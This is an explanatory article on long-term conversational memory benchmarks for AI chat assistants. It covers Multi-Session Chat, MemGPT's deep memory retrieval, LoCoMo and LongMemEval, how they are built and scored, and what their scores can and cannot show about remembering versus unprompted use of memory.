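# What long-term conversational memory benchmarks actually measure

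## How chat assistants remember, and what a memory test can claim

A long-term conversational memory benchmark tests how well an AI chat assistant keeps track of what a person told it in earlier conversations. It usually consists of a history, which is a dated series of past conversations, and a list of questions about it with reference answers. The assistant takes in the conversations, answers the questions and gets a score, normally the percentage it got right. Developers quote these scores when they compare products or argue for a new design, most often those from LoCoMo and LongMemEval. The conclusions a score supports depend on how the assistant retains past conversations and how well answering questions measures remembering.

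### Why a model starts each conversation from nothing

Chat assistants run on large language models, programs that produce text by continuing the text they are given. Training sets a model's internal numbers, called parameters, and chatting with the model does not change them. For this reason, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the model as a function that takes a prompt, returns an answer, and keeps nothing for the next call. OpenAI likewise tells developers that each request to its models is "independent and stateless".

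Within a single conversation, a chat assistant seems to remember what was said because the software around the model resends the earlier turns with each new message. Researchers call one continuous conversation a session. By default, when a user starts a new session, the model receives no text from earlier ones.

One remedy is to keep resending everything, including old sessions, but it must all fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once when it produces a reply. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* gives the size as up to a million tokens, depending on the model (a token is a word or part of one). LongMemEval comes with histories of roughly 115,000 and 1.5 million tokens, and only the shorter fits in a million-token window.

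A model may also fail to use a history that fits in its context window. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows, and *Agent Memory* (2026) describes a U-shaped pattern in which models routinely lose facts from the middle of a long text. Long histories also cost more, since OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses each time the chain gets longer. Still, keeping the whole history is simple and discards nothing, so it is the natural method to compare more elaborate ones against. The full-history baseline is a model that has the whole history in its context window and no other help.

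The other remedy is a memory system, which is software around the model that stores past conversations and brings back parts of them when they seem relevant. Only those parts take up room in the context window. According to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the company's assistant Claude saves individual topics while the user chats and can also search old conversations. ChatGPT's method has changed, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. The first version, from April 2024, relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which composes memories from the chat history without being told to, and in June 2026 it began to roll out a much stronger version.

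### Indexing, retrieval and reading

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits the work of a memory system into three stages: indexing, retrieval and reading. One of its test items illustrates each stage. A user chatting about audiobooks mentions listening to them on a daily commute that takes 45 minutes each way. Suppose that several weeks and many sessions later the user asks, "How long is my commute to work?"

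Indexing turns the audiobook session into stored items. Each item has a value, which is the text the system can later give the model, and a key, which a search compares with the question. The value might be the whole exchange, word for word, or just an extracted fact, such as the user's 45-minute commute each way. Extraction saves space but can lose information. Because the conversation was about audiobooks, a model summarizing it could easily keep the user's taste in books and leave out the commute.

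Wu and colleagues observed this in August 2024, when human annotators typed short histories of three to six sessions into two commercial assistants, Coze and ChatGPT, and then asked questions in a fresh session. Most of Coze's errors came from never recording the fact. ChatGPT usually recorded it straight away but altered it later while compressing its notes. OpenAI has since rebuilt that system, so the result no longer describes the product, but any design that summarises can fail in both ways. Even an accurate record can go out of date. If the user moves house and the journey drops to 20 minutes, the system has to replace the old figure, which the benchmarks call a knowledge update.

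During retrieval, the system turns the user's question into a search query, ranks the stored items by how closely their keys match it, and passes the best few to the model. The commute question is easy because it shares its main word with the stored remark. It gets harder if the user has complained about commuting in a dozen other sessions that match about as well but don't give the time. In the 1.5-million-token histories, with single exchanges as the stored items, Wu and colleagues measured a recall of 0.58 for the five best-ranked items. Recall is roughly the share of the needed evidence that the search found. Adding extracted facts about the user to the keys raised it to 0.64. In both cases, the model answered without a good deal of evidence that was still intact in the store.

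In the next stage, reading, the model works out a reply from the retrieved passages. For the commute question, this is close to copying. If the user asks instead how many hours a week they spend commuting, the model has to double the 45 minutes and find out how many days the user goes in. It can get the calculation wrong even with every relevant passage in view.

Wu and colleagues traced the errors of their best design. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the reader, 14.8% of all answers were wrong even though the evidence was among the ten items retrieved, and another 13.2% were wrong after retrieval had missed evidence. The 28% error rate therefore combined two faults of about equal size, which a developer would fix in quite different ways. A further 8% of answers were right even though retrieval counted as a failure. Most of these answered questions about updated facts, where the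 search missed the old statement but found the new one, which was enough.

The researchers could make this breakdown because they had labelled where each answer lay in the history and could see what their own system retrieved. An outsider testing a commercial assistant often sees only the reply. "I don't know how long your commute is" looks the same whether the system never stored the remark, stored it but failed to find it, or found it and passed it to a model that failed to use it. Failures of the full-history baseline are easier to interpret because it has no indexing or retrieval to go wrong.

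### What a score is evidence of

Even if the assistant answers "45 minutes each way" and gets most of the other questions right, it may not have a good memory. A test's score is distinct from its construct, which is the ability the test is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly. Memory can't be measured directly, so researchers have to pick something observable and argue that it tracks the ability. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects that ability.

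*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: the phenomenon (here, long-term memory), a task that stands in for it (answering questions about a history), a metric (the share of correct answers), and the claim people make from the result. Each part can go wrong separately. The paper's 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 78% defined the phenomenon they were meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% presented at least some evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The review covers benchmarks of every sort, so it does not show that memory tests in particular are invalid, but it is a reason to check their validity rather than assume it.

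A correct answer can be worded in different ways, such as "45 minutes" or "three quarters of an hour", so many memory tests use a language model as a judge to mark each answer right or wrong against a reference answer. Wu and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. This suggests the marking is reliable, but doesn't show whether the test asks the right questions.

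That second worry is the more serious one for memory. It concerns what psychologists who design tests call content validity, which is whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) argues that existing conversational tests typically rely on a similarity in meaning between the question and some earlier passage, and so treat memory as a retrieval problem. This appears to matter in practice. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that models with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo fell to between 40% and 60% on MemoryArena, a benchmark in which later parts of a task depend on what the system learned in earlier parts. MemoryArena also involves web navigation and formal reasoning, so memory may not account for the whole drop, but no one could have predicted the drop from the LoCoMo scores alone.

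### Answering, using and pursuing

"Remembering" covers at least three distinct behaviours that a test could look for. For example, the same commuter might also have told the assistant in March about wanting to move closer to the office before the summer.

The simplest memory behaviour is answering a question about something the user said earlier. For example, the user asks how long their commute is, and the assistant replies that it takes 45 minutes each way. The assistant can tell from the question what to look for.

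Unprompted use means bringing a remembered fact into a reply or action when nobody asked for that fact. For example, a user with a nine o'clock meeting at the office asks when to set the alarm, and the assistant allows for the 45-minute commute it remembers, though the user hasn't mentioned it. OpenAI describes testing for this by checking whether ChatGPT suggests vegetarian dishes when a user who has said they are vegetarian asks for help with meal preparation. The boundary between prompted and unprompted use is a little blurry. In another of OpenAI's examples, the user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", a phrase that partly prompts the assistant to recall the stored fact.

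Spontaneous pursuit is acting towards an earlier aim when neither the present request nor a standing instruction calls for it. In May the user asks for help tidying a spreadsheet. The assistant tidies it, and then goes and looks up flats near the office, because the move it heard about in March has not happened yet. The clause about standing instructions is doing real work in this definition. Had the user said in March, "check for new flats whenever we talk", the identical search in May would be obedience to an assigned aim, one that the user gave the assistant. (Whether anyone would want an assistant that pursues things spontaneously is a separate matter. Plenty of people would find the flat search intrusive.)

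Two terms from psychology map onto part of this scale. Retrospective memory is remembering past information, usually when someone asks for it. Prospective memory is remembering to do something later, at the right moment, without being asked again. *The Future Orientation of Past Memory* gives the example of a naughty joke, where recalling how it goes is retrospective and remembering not to tell it in front of certain people is prospective. *The benefits of mind wandering on a naturalistic prospective memory task* explains that prospective memory depends partly on retrospective memory. For example, a person who means to buy bread on the way home also has to recall that it was bread.

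An assistant uses retrospective memory when it answers a question about something it was told. Using the same stored facts unprompted is partly prospective, because the assistant has to notice for itself that one of them matters now. In a clear case of prospective memory, the user says "when I next mention my landlord, remind me to ask about the notice period", and the assistant gives the reminder when the landlord comes up two weeks later. Because the user supplied both the aim and the occasion, this still falls short of spontaneous pursuit, in which the assistant takes up an aim by itself.

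Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, observe that existing evaluations concentrate on retrospective memory, tested through explicit questions. In one of their own scenarios, a cello is in the trunk of a car, and the assistant should mention it when the user announces, many turns later, that they have arrived. For comparison, the model is also asked directly, after the same conversation, where the cello is. This pairing is useful because it shows when a model has kept the information but failed to bring it up. Zhang and colleagues call bringing it up prospective memory, although nobody in the conversation asked for a reminder, which puts it close to unprompted use on the scale used here.

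### Why the difference matters for claims about agency

People arguing about whether AI systems are agents often treat persistence, such as keeping the same aims over time, as a mark of agency. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) define autonomy as "sustained goal-directed control", in which a system selects and revises its actions under delegated authority. Among other questions, they ask whether a system's objectives, memory, credentials and obligations survive across steps, interruptions or episodes. They insist that these kinds of persistence are not interchangeable. For example, a memory of past episodes is different from a task record that lets a system resume unfinished work.

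If the commuter's assistant still has the note "wants to move closer to the office" in its store in May, it will answer correctly when asked about the user's aim. A benchmark will count that answer as a success, but the result doesn't show whether the note affects what the assistant does when the user asks about something else.

It is easy to read too much into a memory score, and product descriptions do little to prevent it. Anthropic writes that memory turns Claude into "a knowledgeable collaborator that builds understanding over time". A reader who sees that sentence next to a 90% memory score may well picture an assistant that carries projects forward between conversations. The tests that companies describe are more modest. OpenAI says it looks for memory that carries useful context forward, follows preferences and constraints, and stays current as time passes. It describes testing all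 of these through the assistant's response to a prompt, so an assistant could do well on every test without ever acting unprompted.

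## Multi-Session Chat and deep memory retrieval, the first tests

Multi-Session Chat (2021) and deep memory retrieval (2023) were the first tests of chatbots' memory of earlier conversations. LoCoMo and LongMemEval have since replaced both. The older tests still matter because the papers that introduced them also measured whether chatbots used what they remembered without being asked, which most later papers don't.

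### Multi-Session Chat

In 2021, chatbots were usually trained and tested on single conversations of 2 to 15 turns. BlenderBot, Facebook's leading chatbot, could process only 128 tokens at a time. *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (Xu, Szlam and Weston, 2021) introduced Multi-Session Chat to study longer acquaintance. In this collection of written conversations, the same two characters meet for up to five sessions.

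The speakers were crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, and each played a persona, a character described in a few sentences about their traits, experiences and opinions. For the first session, Xu and colleagues reused an existing collection of chats between strangers. For each later session, they picked a gap at random, either one to seven hours or one to seven days, and told two workers to chat as if that much time had passed. The two workers might not be the people who had played the characters before, so they relied mainly on summaries of the earlier sessions that other workers had written. Much of what looks like remembering in Multi-Session Chat therefore comes from workers reading summaries of conversations they may not have taken part in.

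The five-session conversations used for testing have about 66 messages each. Xu and colleagues report an average length of 1,614 tokens, more than twelve times BlenderBot's limit but about a seventieth of the length of the shorter LongMemEval history.

Their main score was perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. In these tests, the text was the human speaker's actual next message. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Formally, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each token.

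Access to earlier sessions hardly helped over a whole session, with perplexity at 9.3 to 9.5 without them and 9.1 to 9.2 with them. It helped much more on the first message of a session, where perplexity was about 10 to 11 without the history and about 7.6 to 8.5 with it. In the middle of a session, a model can follow the conversation from the last few messages. At the start there are no recent messages to use, and the human speakers tended to open with something they knew about the other character. For these first messages, human-written summaries worked slightly better than the full text, with perplexity at 7.0 to 8.0. Telling the model how long ago the last session was made almost no difference, which is not very surprising since the gap existed only in the instructions.

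These results show that earlier sessions contain useful information and that a model can learn to use it, but not that any particular reply was right about the past. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) calls perplexity an indirect indicator of memory because it doesn't measure whether a reply is based on the correct part of the history. The benefit of more history also depends on the model. In *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (2026), more history made predictions worse, with a perplexity of 40.8 on fifth sessions for the full prompt and 26.3 when the text was cut short.

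### Counting references to earlier topics

Xu and colleagues also had people talk to the bots. A crowdworker played one of the characters, received a summary of the first four sessions, and then held the fifth with a bot playing the other character. After each message from the bot, the worker ticked boxes to describe it. One box was for references to something the worker's character had mentioned in an earlier session, and another was for references to something the bot's own character had mentioned in one.

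The original BlenderBot referred to its partner's earlier topics in 14.5% of its messages. A version that stored summaries of past sessions and retrieved from them did so in 33.8%. Both versions referred to their own earlier topics in about 20% of messages.

This was a measurement of unprompted use, made three years before LoCoMo appeared. Workers were told to have a natural conversation, and nobody had to quiz the bot about the past. The measure was rough, though. A worker who had just read the summary could raise an old topic first, and the bot's reply might then be ticked even if it showed little about the bot's memory. Training also raised the rate without giving the bot any real access to the past. A bot that Xu and colleagues had trained on Multi-Session Chat reached 21.8%, even though it could read only 128 tokens, or a handful of messages. Perhaps it had learned to talk like someone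 catching up with a friend, and sometimes mentioned an old topic by luck.

The workers also found 62.1% of messages engaging from the bot that referred to its partner's topics 33.8% of the time, against 53.0% for the original. Xu and colleagues thought these references were likely an important reason. The link is loose, though, since the bot with the best overall rating, 3.68 out of 5, referred to its partner's topics in only 26.4% of its messages.

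Facebook considered this behaviour a selling point. Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), the announcement of the next BlenderBot, describes a bot that might bring up American football weeks after a chat about Tom Brady, and advertises a 55 percent improvement in the use of previous sessions. That figure comes from ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0*, the project's results page, which lists "correct uses of previous sessions" at 17.2% for the old bot and 26.7% for the new one. Each percentage is exactly the average of two rates from Xu and colleagues, one for the partner's topics and one for the bot's own, so "correct" seems to mean only that workers ticked the response, with no separate check of accuracy. The 26.7% is also for a version without internet search. The model that combined search with memory, which was the point of the release, scored 24.3%, an improvement of about 41 percent.

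### MemGPT and the question in a sixth session

Two years later, *MemGPT* (Packer, Fang and colleagues, 2023) borrowed an idea from computer operating systems, which move data between a small fast memory and a large slow disk. In the system of the same name, the context window serves as the fast memory and includes a short notepad that the model can edit. The complete log of past messages is stored outside the window. The model controls when to write on the notepad or search the log by producing commands that the surrounding software carries out.

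Packer and colleagues designed a task called deep memory retrieval to test whether MemGPT stayed consistent with what the speakers had said before. They added a sixth session, containing a single question and its answer, to the Multi-Session Chat conversations. A separate language model wrote both, under instructions to ask something that only the earlier sessions could answer. The question explicitly referred to a past conversation and had a very narrow range of acceptable answers.

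The deep memory retrieval test scores replies in two ways, with an automatic judge like LongMemEval's and with ROUGE-L recall. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference answer. If the reference is "45 minutes each way" and the assistant replies, "You told me it takes about 45 minutes to get there each way," all four reference words appear in order, so recall is 4/4, or 1. Precision, which divides by the length of the reply instead, is only 4/13. Recall suits wordy chatbots because it doesn't penalize extra words, but it also gives full marks to "I can't remember if you said 45 minutes each way."

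In the best-known result, the judge marked 92.5% of GPT-4's answers correct with MemGPT and 32.1% without it. The two conditions also differed in the information available. MemGPT could search the complete log, whereas plain GPT-4 saw only a summary of the five sessions and could not recover details that the summary had dropped. Packer and colleagues describe this kind of summarizing as "inherently lossy".

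In the first version of the paper, MemGPT scored 82.4%. GPT-4 scored 63.0% with a summary of all five sessions, but 79.2% with the full text of the latest session and a summary of the other four. Restoring the full text of that one session closed most of the gap with MemGPT. GPT-4 didn't need a summary, since by Packer and colleagues' table its context window had room for about 140 messages and the five sessions came to around 60. *Zep* (2025), a paper on a rival memory system, reports that a later GPT-4 model given the full conversation did about as well as MemGPT.

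The prompts in the later version of *MemGPT* were uneven too. Plain GPT-4 could reply "NO ANSWER", while MemGPT was told to guess and the judge was told to be generous. A refusal and a wrong guess both score zero, so guessing can only raise the score. These instructions all favour MemGPT, but it is unclear how much of the drop from 63.0% to 32.1% for GPT-4 with a summary comes from them.

### The conversation-opener task

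Packer and colleagues also asked whether MemGPT would "spontaneously incorporate long-range user information" into its messages. They tested this at the start of a new session, when history had mattered most in Multi-Session Chat. The agent wrote the opening message, and they measured how similar it was to each line of the user's persona. One score was the similarity to the closest line, and another was the average similarity to the closest three.

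One of the users was studying for the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and liked coffee and tea. The human-written opener in the dataset was a question about the test date. MemGPT's opener mentioned a fresh pot of tea, the user's coffee and a late night of LSAT study. MemGPT's openers averaged 0.817 on the closest-line score, and the human ones averaged 0.823.

The researchers then removed the notepad, leaving MemGPT with only the searchable log. The score fell to 0.749, and the sample opener became an empty greeting about "the world of shared ideas". The log still contained the LSAT, the coffee and everything else, but Packer and colleagues explain that MemGPT generally did not search it before writing an opener. In deep memory retrieval, a question about the past prompted MemGPT to search the same kind of log, and it usually found the answer.

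That finding is more useful than the scores. A version that wrote empty greetings still scored 0.749, compared with 0.823 for people, so the measure barely separated good openers from bad ones. It also gave higher scores to messages crammed with persona details, whether or not those details were welcome. And although the agent chose what to mention, the task determined when it spoke.

In the LSAT opener, the user wants to become a lawyer, and the agent brings up the exam unasked. This is about as close as these early tests came to an agent taking up a goal from an earlier session, but the agent only talks about the exam. Neither Multi-Session Chat nor the opener task gave the agent a way to act on a user's goal or checked whether it would.

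### What later papers kept

*Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 52 memory systems from 2023 to 2026. LoCoMo and LongMemEval made up 62% of all pairings of a system with a benchmark. Deep memory retrieval appeared only twice, and Multi-Session Chat fell under "Other". All 52 systems reported accuracy.

*Zep* criticizes the deep memory retrieval benchmark because its conversations are short and each question asks for a single fact. It also finds some of the wording ambiguous, such as a question about a "weird hobby" when nobody in the conversation had called the hobby weird. The paper still reports its system's score on the benchmark, then uses LongMemEval as a harder test.

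Multi-Session Chat has stayed in use longer, often as source material for new questions. *Memory-R1* (2025) uses it in MemGPT's question format, and *AgentMemBench* (2026) takes 104 scored questions from 50 of its conversations. In *DiaLong*, Bianchi, Aslan and Saito (2026) found the original dialogues too short and "somewhat artificial", so they had GPT-4 smooth and lengthen them. They then asked models to sort statements about each session into true and false. *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026) describes the same dataset as "authentic human-to-human interactions", although the speakers were strangers playing assigned characters.

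Some researchers still have models write replies to these conversations. *G-Long* (2026) scores the replies by their overlap with the human reply and by a language model's ratings of coherence, engagingness and fluency. It also includes a human comparison on 50 samples. None of the automatic scores measures how often a bot brings up an earlier topic.

The opener is now mainly a product feature. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), a study of people talking with an AI companion, the software prompts the model before each new session to write a friendly ice-breaker that refers to the last conversation, so the opener shows that the model can follow an instruction. *Interpersonal Memory Matters* (2025) stays closer to the original idea. In its generated conversations, the user may not mention the past, and the chatbot must judge whether to bring it up. Other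 studies of unprompted memory use have followed, but they are separate from the benchmarks whose scores developers usually quote.

Narrow questions probably replaced the older measures because they have reference answers, which let a language model mark thousands of replies cheaply. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, needed people to hold whole conversations and label about 650 messages for each bot. The older measures were also crude, so few researchers probably regretted losing them.

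Still, the version of MemGPT that never looked at its log before greeting the user would have scored well on a benchmark made only of questions. The workers' ratings also measured whether people enjoyed talking to a bot that brought up the past. Accuracy on questions can't distinguish welcome reminders from irritating ones, because it counts only facts the user asked for.

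## How LoCoMo and LongMemEval are built and scored

LoCoMo and LongMemEval, like deep memory retrieval, test memory with questions about conversations that are already over. Researchers wrote LoCoMo's questions after producing whole conversations, but they wrote each LongMemEval question first and then built a history around its answer.

### How LoCoMo's conversations came about

Maharana, Lee and colleagues created LoCoMo in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024) because existing studies of long conversations covered no more than five sessions. Language models wrote the conversations, and people corrected them.

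Each LoCoMo conversation starts with two virtual speakers, each run by a language model. Each speaker has a persona and an event graph, which is a dated timeline of up to 25 life events with links from causes to consequences. In one conversation, Nate's timeline includes getting a new dog and later arranging a playdate with a neighbour's dog. The other speaker, Joanna, has pet allergies, and her messages have to be consistent with them.

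The two LoCoMo speakers then chatted over multiple sessions, sometimes sending each other pictures. Each speaker was a model with a memory module that retrieved relevant history while the model wrote. Finally, human annotators edited the conversations to make them consistent over time and match the event graphs. Apart from these edits, the speakers could refer back only to history that their memory modules had retrieved.

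*Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) calls LoCoMo's dialogues "human-human", and Wu and colleagues also list LoCoMo among the benchmarks built on human-human conversations. The label fits the roles, at least, since both characters are people and neither is an assistant. The system under test therefore never took part in the conversation. It reads what Joanna and Nate told each other and answers questions about both of them, which is closer to reading strangers' messages than to remembering one's own user.

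### Three tasks, and the one that later papers kept

LoCoMo has three tasks. The first is question answering, with five types of question, including questions about facts stated in a single place and "adversarial" questions that the conversation can't answer.

The second task is event summarization. A model reads the conversation and summarizes what happened in each speaker's life and how those events caused one another. The speaker's event graph serves as the answer key, so no one has to write a reference summary. This scoring is fair only if the events in the graph came up in the conversation, which is one reason the human editing mattered.

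In the third task, dialogue generation, a model writes a speaker's next message, including any picture. The message should draw on relevant earlier sessions and fit the story so far. Of the three tasks, this one comes closest to testing unprompted use of memory, because the model has no question to guide it to the relevant memory.

A LoCoMo score in a recent paper is nearly always a question-answering score, because later researchers have mostly dropped the other two tasks, event summarization and dialogue generation. *AMA* (2026), a paper on a memory system, describes all three tasks but tests its system only on question answering. *ENGRAM* (Patel and Patel, 2025), *LycheeMemory V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) also report only question-answering results. The testing tool EvalScope leaves out the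 other two tasks as well, according to its *LoCoMo* manual page.

Many papers also drop the adversarial questions, which cuts the public set by 22%, from 1,986 questions to 1,540. Patel and Patel call this common practice, and *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) does it "following prior work". *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) gives two reasons: most of the systems in its comparison don't support such questions, and the questions mainly test whether a model can detect that no answer exists. The remaining questions all have answers, so a system that makes something up when it retrieves nothing scores no worse than if it had said it didn't know.

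Those 1,540 questions are also unevenly divided among the types. By Li and colleagues' count, 841 need only one localized fact, 321 concern time, 282 combine evidence from several places, and 96 are "open-domain" questions, whose wording may have little in common with the evidence. The overall score is the share of correct answers, so the single-fact questions account for more than half of it. Li and colleagues' system got only 67.7% of the open-domain questions right but scored 89.2% overall. With the four types weighted equally, it would have scored 83.7%.

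### Two datasets under one name

Descriptions of LoCoMo give different figures because there are two versions of the dataset. Maharana and colleagues posted the first preprint on 27 February 2024. It described 50 conversations, which the team put online without the questions. In March, the GitHub user praeclarumjj3 (2024) asked for the missing material in *Evaluation Benchmark Details*. Maharana eventually replied that the team had released an annotated set to accompany the paper published at ACL 2024. This set kept only the longest conversations from the original 50.

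| | First preprint | Published paper and public release |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50 | 10 |
| Average turns per conversation | about 300 | about 600 |
| Average tokens per conversation | about 9,000 | about 16,000 |
| Most sessions in one conversation | 35 | 32 |
| Questions | 7,512 | 1,986 |

Some sources still use LoCoMo's old figures. Its project page gives 300 turns and 9,000 tokens, and *Hindsight is 20/20* (December 2025) repeats the preprint's numbers to the decimal place. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (June 2026) describes 50 conversations with roughly 200 questions each, or about 10,000 questions, which is more than any version has. The preprint had about 150 questions per conversation and the release has about 199, so the description seems to mix the two.

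LoCoMo's ten conversations are a small sample. The 1,986 questions concern only 20 invented people, with about 200 questions per conversation. A system that handles one conversation badly, for example by confusing the two speakers, can lose many points for a single fault. A difference of one or two percentage points between two systems might not hold on a different set of conversations.

LoCoMo's conversations are also short by current standards. About 60 of them fit in a million-token context window. As Patel and Patel point out, a single conversation generally fits in a modern context window, so a developer can nearly always run the full-history baseline alongside a memory system.

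### How LongMemEval hides its answers

Wu and colleagues first posted LongMemEval in October 2024. They argued that earlier benchmarks did not reflect how people use assistants, because many contained only conversations between people and their histories typically had a fixed length of a few thousand tokens, too short to stay difficult as systems improved. They also argued that the questions covered too few memory abilities, leaving out, for example, recall of what the assistant itself had said.

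LongMemEval's questions started from a list of 164 user attributes in five categories, including belongings, lifestyle and life events. For each attribute, a language model wrote background paragraphs about an imaginary user and proposed questions with answers. These proposals lacked depth and variety, so human experts filtered and rewrote all of them. The experts then split each answer into the statements it depends on. For example, the answer to "How many hours do I work in a typical week during peak campaign seasons?" is 50, which depends on the statements that the user works 40 hours in an average week and that peak seasons add ten.

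Each statement went into a separate evidence session, a chat in which one model played the user and another the assistant. The model playing the user had to reveal the fact indirectly, while asking for something else. For example, a user who has bought a car asks about car insurance, and the user mentions the ten extra hours while asking for help with a résumé. Experts then checked that each session contained its fact, varied where the fact appeared, made stiff wording more colloquial, and marked the fact's location. Building the dataset took about 400 hours of human work.

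The rest of each history is filler. Some of it is simulated chats based on other attributes that don't conflict with the evidence, and the rest comes from ShareGPT and UltraChat, two public collections of chats with assistants. A program inserts the evidence sessions at random among the filler and gives every session a plausible date. Wu and colleagues offer two standard settings that differ in the amount of filler. LongMemEval-S has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens per question, and LongMemEval-M has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

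LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history, so a system that handles one history badly loses only one point, but the separate histories require much more computation. A system processes about 160,000 tokens to take in all of LoCoMo, about 57 million for LongMemEval-S, and 750 million for LongMemEval-M. Many memory systems call a language model on every few messages they store, so this difference can be expensive, and it may help explain why LoCoMo remains popular.

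### The question comes last

Wu and colleagues define a test item formally as a set of four things, (S, q, t_q, a). S is the history, a list of dated sessions from the earliest to the latest:

S = [(t₁, S₁), (t₂, S₂), …, (t_N, S_N)]

Here S₁ is the first session, t₁ is its date, and N is the number of sessions. The other three parts are the question q, its date t_q, and the answer a. In the example about working hours, S includes evidence sessions from 1 May and 3 May 2024, with filler around them, q is the question about peak seasons, t_q is 20 May 2024, and a is "50". For open-ended questions, a is a short description of what a good answer would contain.

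The question needs a date because some answers depend on when the user asks. In one item, the answer is the number of months since the user's last museum visit with a friend.

The definition also requires that t_q > t_N, so the question always comes after every session. The system receives the sessions one at a time, with both the user's and the assistant's messages already written, and its first reply is its answer to q. If a user asked for help planning a holiday on 10 May, a thoughtful assistant might mention the busy season at work, but LongMemEval can't test for this. LoCoMo has the same limitation, since its questions are about complete conversations.

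Some LongMemEval questions leave the relevant fact unstated. In one, the user asks for accessories that would suit their photography setup, and the reference answer specifies suggestions compatible with Sony equipment, which the user mentioned in an earlier session. Li and colleagues count 30 such questions among the 500. Even in these questions, the user's request determines when the assistant uses its memory.

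### Token F1: comparing words

LoCoMo's original score for answers is token F1, which compares the words of a reply with the words of the reference answer. Precision is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Unlike the recall score used in deep memory retrieval, F1 penalizes extra words. It also ignores word order.

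EvalScope's page gives an example LoCoMo question, "When did Caroline go to the LGBTQ support group?", with the reference answer "7 May 2023". According to *adaptive_memory 0.2.1*, a software package with an adapted copy of LoCoMo's scoring code, the code prepares the model's answer and the reference answer before counting matching words. It removes punctuation and articles, ignores capital letters, and reduces words to their stems, so that "walked" and "walking" match.

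Suppose the reference answer is "7 May 2023" and one system answers "8 May 2023", which is wrong. Two of its three words match, so precision and recall are both 2/3, and F1 is 0.67. Another system correctly answers, "Caroline went to the support group on 7 May 2023." This sentence has nine words once "the" is removed, and only three of them are in the reference. Precision is 3/9 and recall is 3/3, so F1 is 0.50, which is lower than the wrong answer's score.

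A developer can reduce this problem by asking for short answers. EvalScope prompts the model for a short phrase, in the exact words of the conversation where possible. But the score then depends partly on how well the model follows that instruction, so two systems with the same memory can get different scores because one gives longer answers.

Patel and Patel's results show how large the effect can be. Of the six memory systems they compared, theirs had the lowest overall F1, 21.1, but the highest score from an automatic judge, 77.6. The system with the highest F1, 44.2, got 73.0 from the judge. They attribute their low F1 to longer replies and treat the judge's score as the main result. That choice favors their system, but it is reasonable. As they point out, an answer that gives someone's birth month as March instead of February is wrong, even though nearly all its words match the correct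 answer.

### Recall@k: scoring the search separately

Wu and colleagues marked where each answer lies, so they could also score retrieval without looking at the reply. Recall@k is the share of the needed items that appear in the first k search results.

One LongMemEval question asks, "How many musical instruments do I currently own?" The answer is four, and the evidence is spread over four statements, about a digital piano, an electric guitar, an acoustic guitar and a drum set. Suppose a search for this question returns the following items:

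| Rank | What the stored item is about | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electric guitar | Yes |
| 2 | Concert tickets | No |
| 3 | Digital piano | Yes |
| 4 | Guitar lessons for a nephew | No |
| 5 | Acoustic guitar | Yes |
| 6 | A music streaming service | No |
| 7 | Drum set | Yes |

The first five items include three of the four needed ones, so Recall@5 is 0.75. The first seven include all four, so Recall@7 is 1. A model that gets only the first five items will probably answer "three", which is wrong. A search can therefore find most of the evidence and still not give the model enough to answer correctly.

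Recall@k also depends on the size of the stored items. Ten whole sessions contain far more text than ten single exchanges, so they are more likely to include the evidence, but the model has more to read. In the 1.5-million-token setting, Wu and colleagues' best search over whole sessions reached a Recall@10 of 0.86, and GPT-4o answered 70% of the questions correctly. With single exchanges, Recall@10 was lower, at 0.78, but accuracy was slightly higher, at 72%.

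### The automatic judge

LongMemEval's main score comes from an automatic judge, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o that follows instructions written for each type of question. The judge can accept correct answers that token F1 would score poorly. In an example published by Vectorize, the company behind the memory system Hindsight, the user asked for their previous last name, and the reference answer was "Johnson". The system replied that the name had been Johnson and added that the user had recently changed it to Winters. The judge accepted this reply, but token F1 would have given it about 0.13 because only one of the reply's 15 words is in the reference.

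Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4o agrees with human experts more than 97% of the time when it judges answers to LongMemEval's questions. Li and colleagues used the same instructions with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, so that figure doesn't necessarily apply to their judge. LoCoMo originally had no automatic judge for its questions, and later researchers added their own.

Patel and Patel ran their whole evaluation three times because a judge can give different verdicts on the same reply. They reported an overall score of 77.55 with a standard deviation of 0.13. The small spread shows that the result is repeatable, but it would be just as small if the judge made the same mistakes every time. Even a careful judge can't make up for a wrong reference answer, and penfieldlabs reports errors in 6.4% of LoCoMo's answer key in *We audited LoCoMo*.

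### Older tests behind the design

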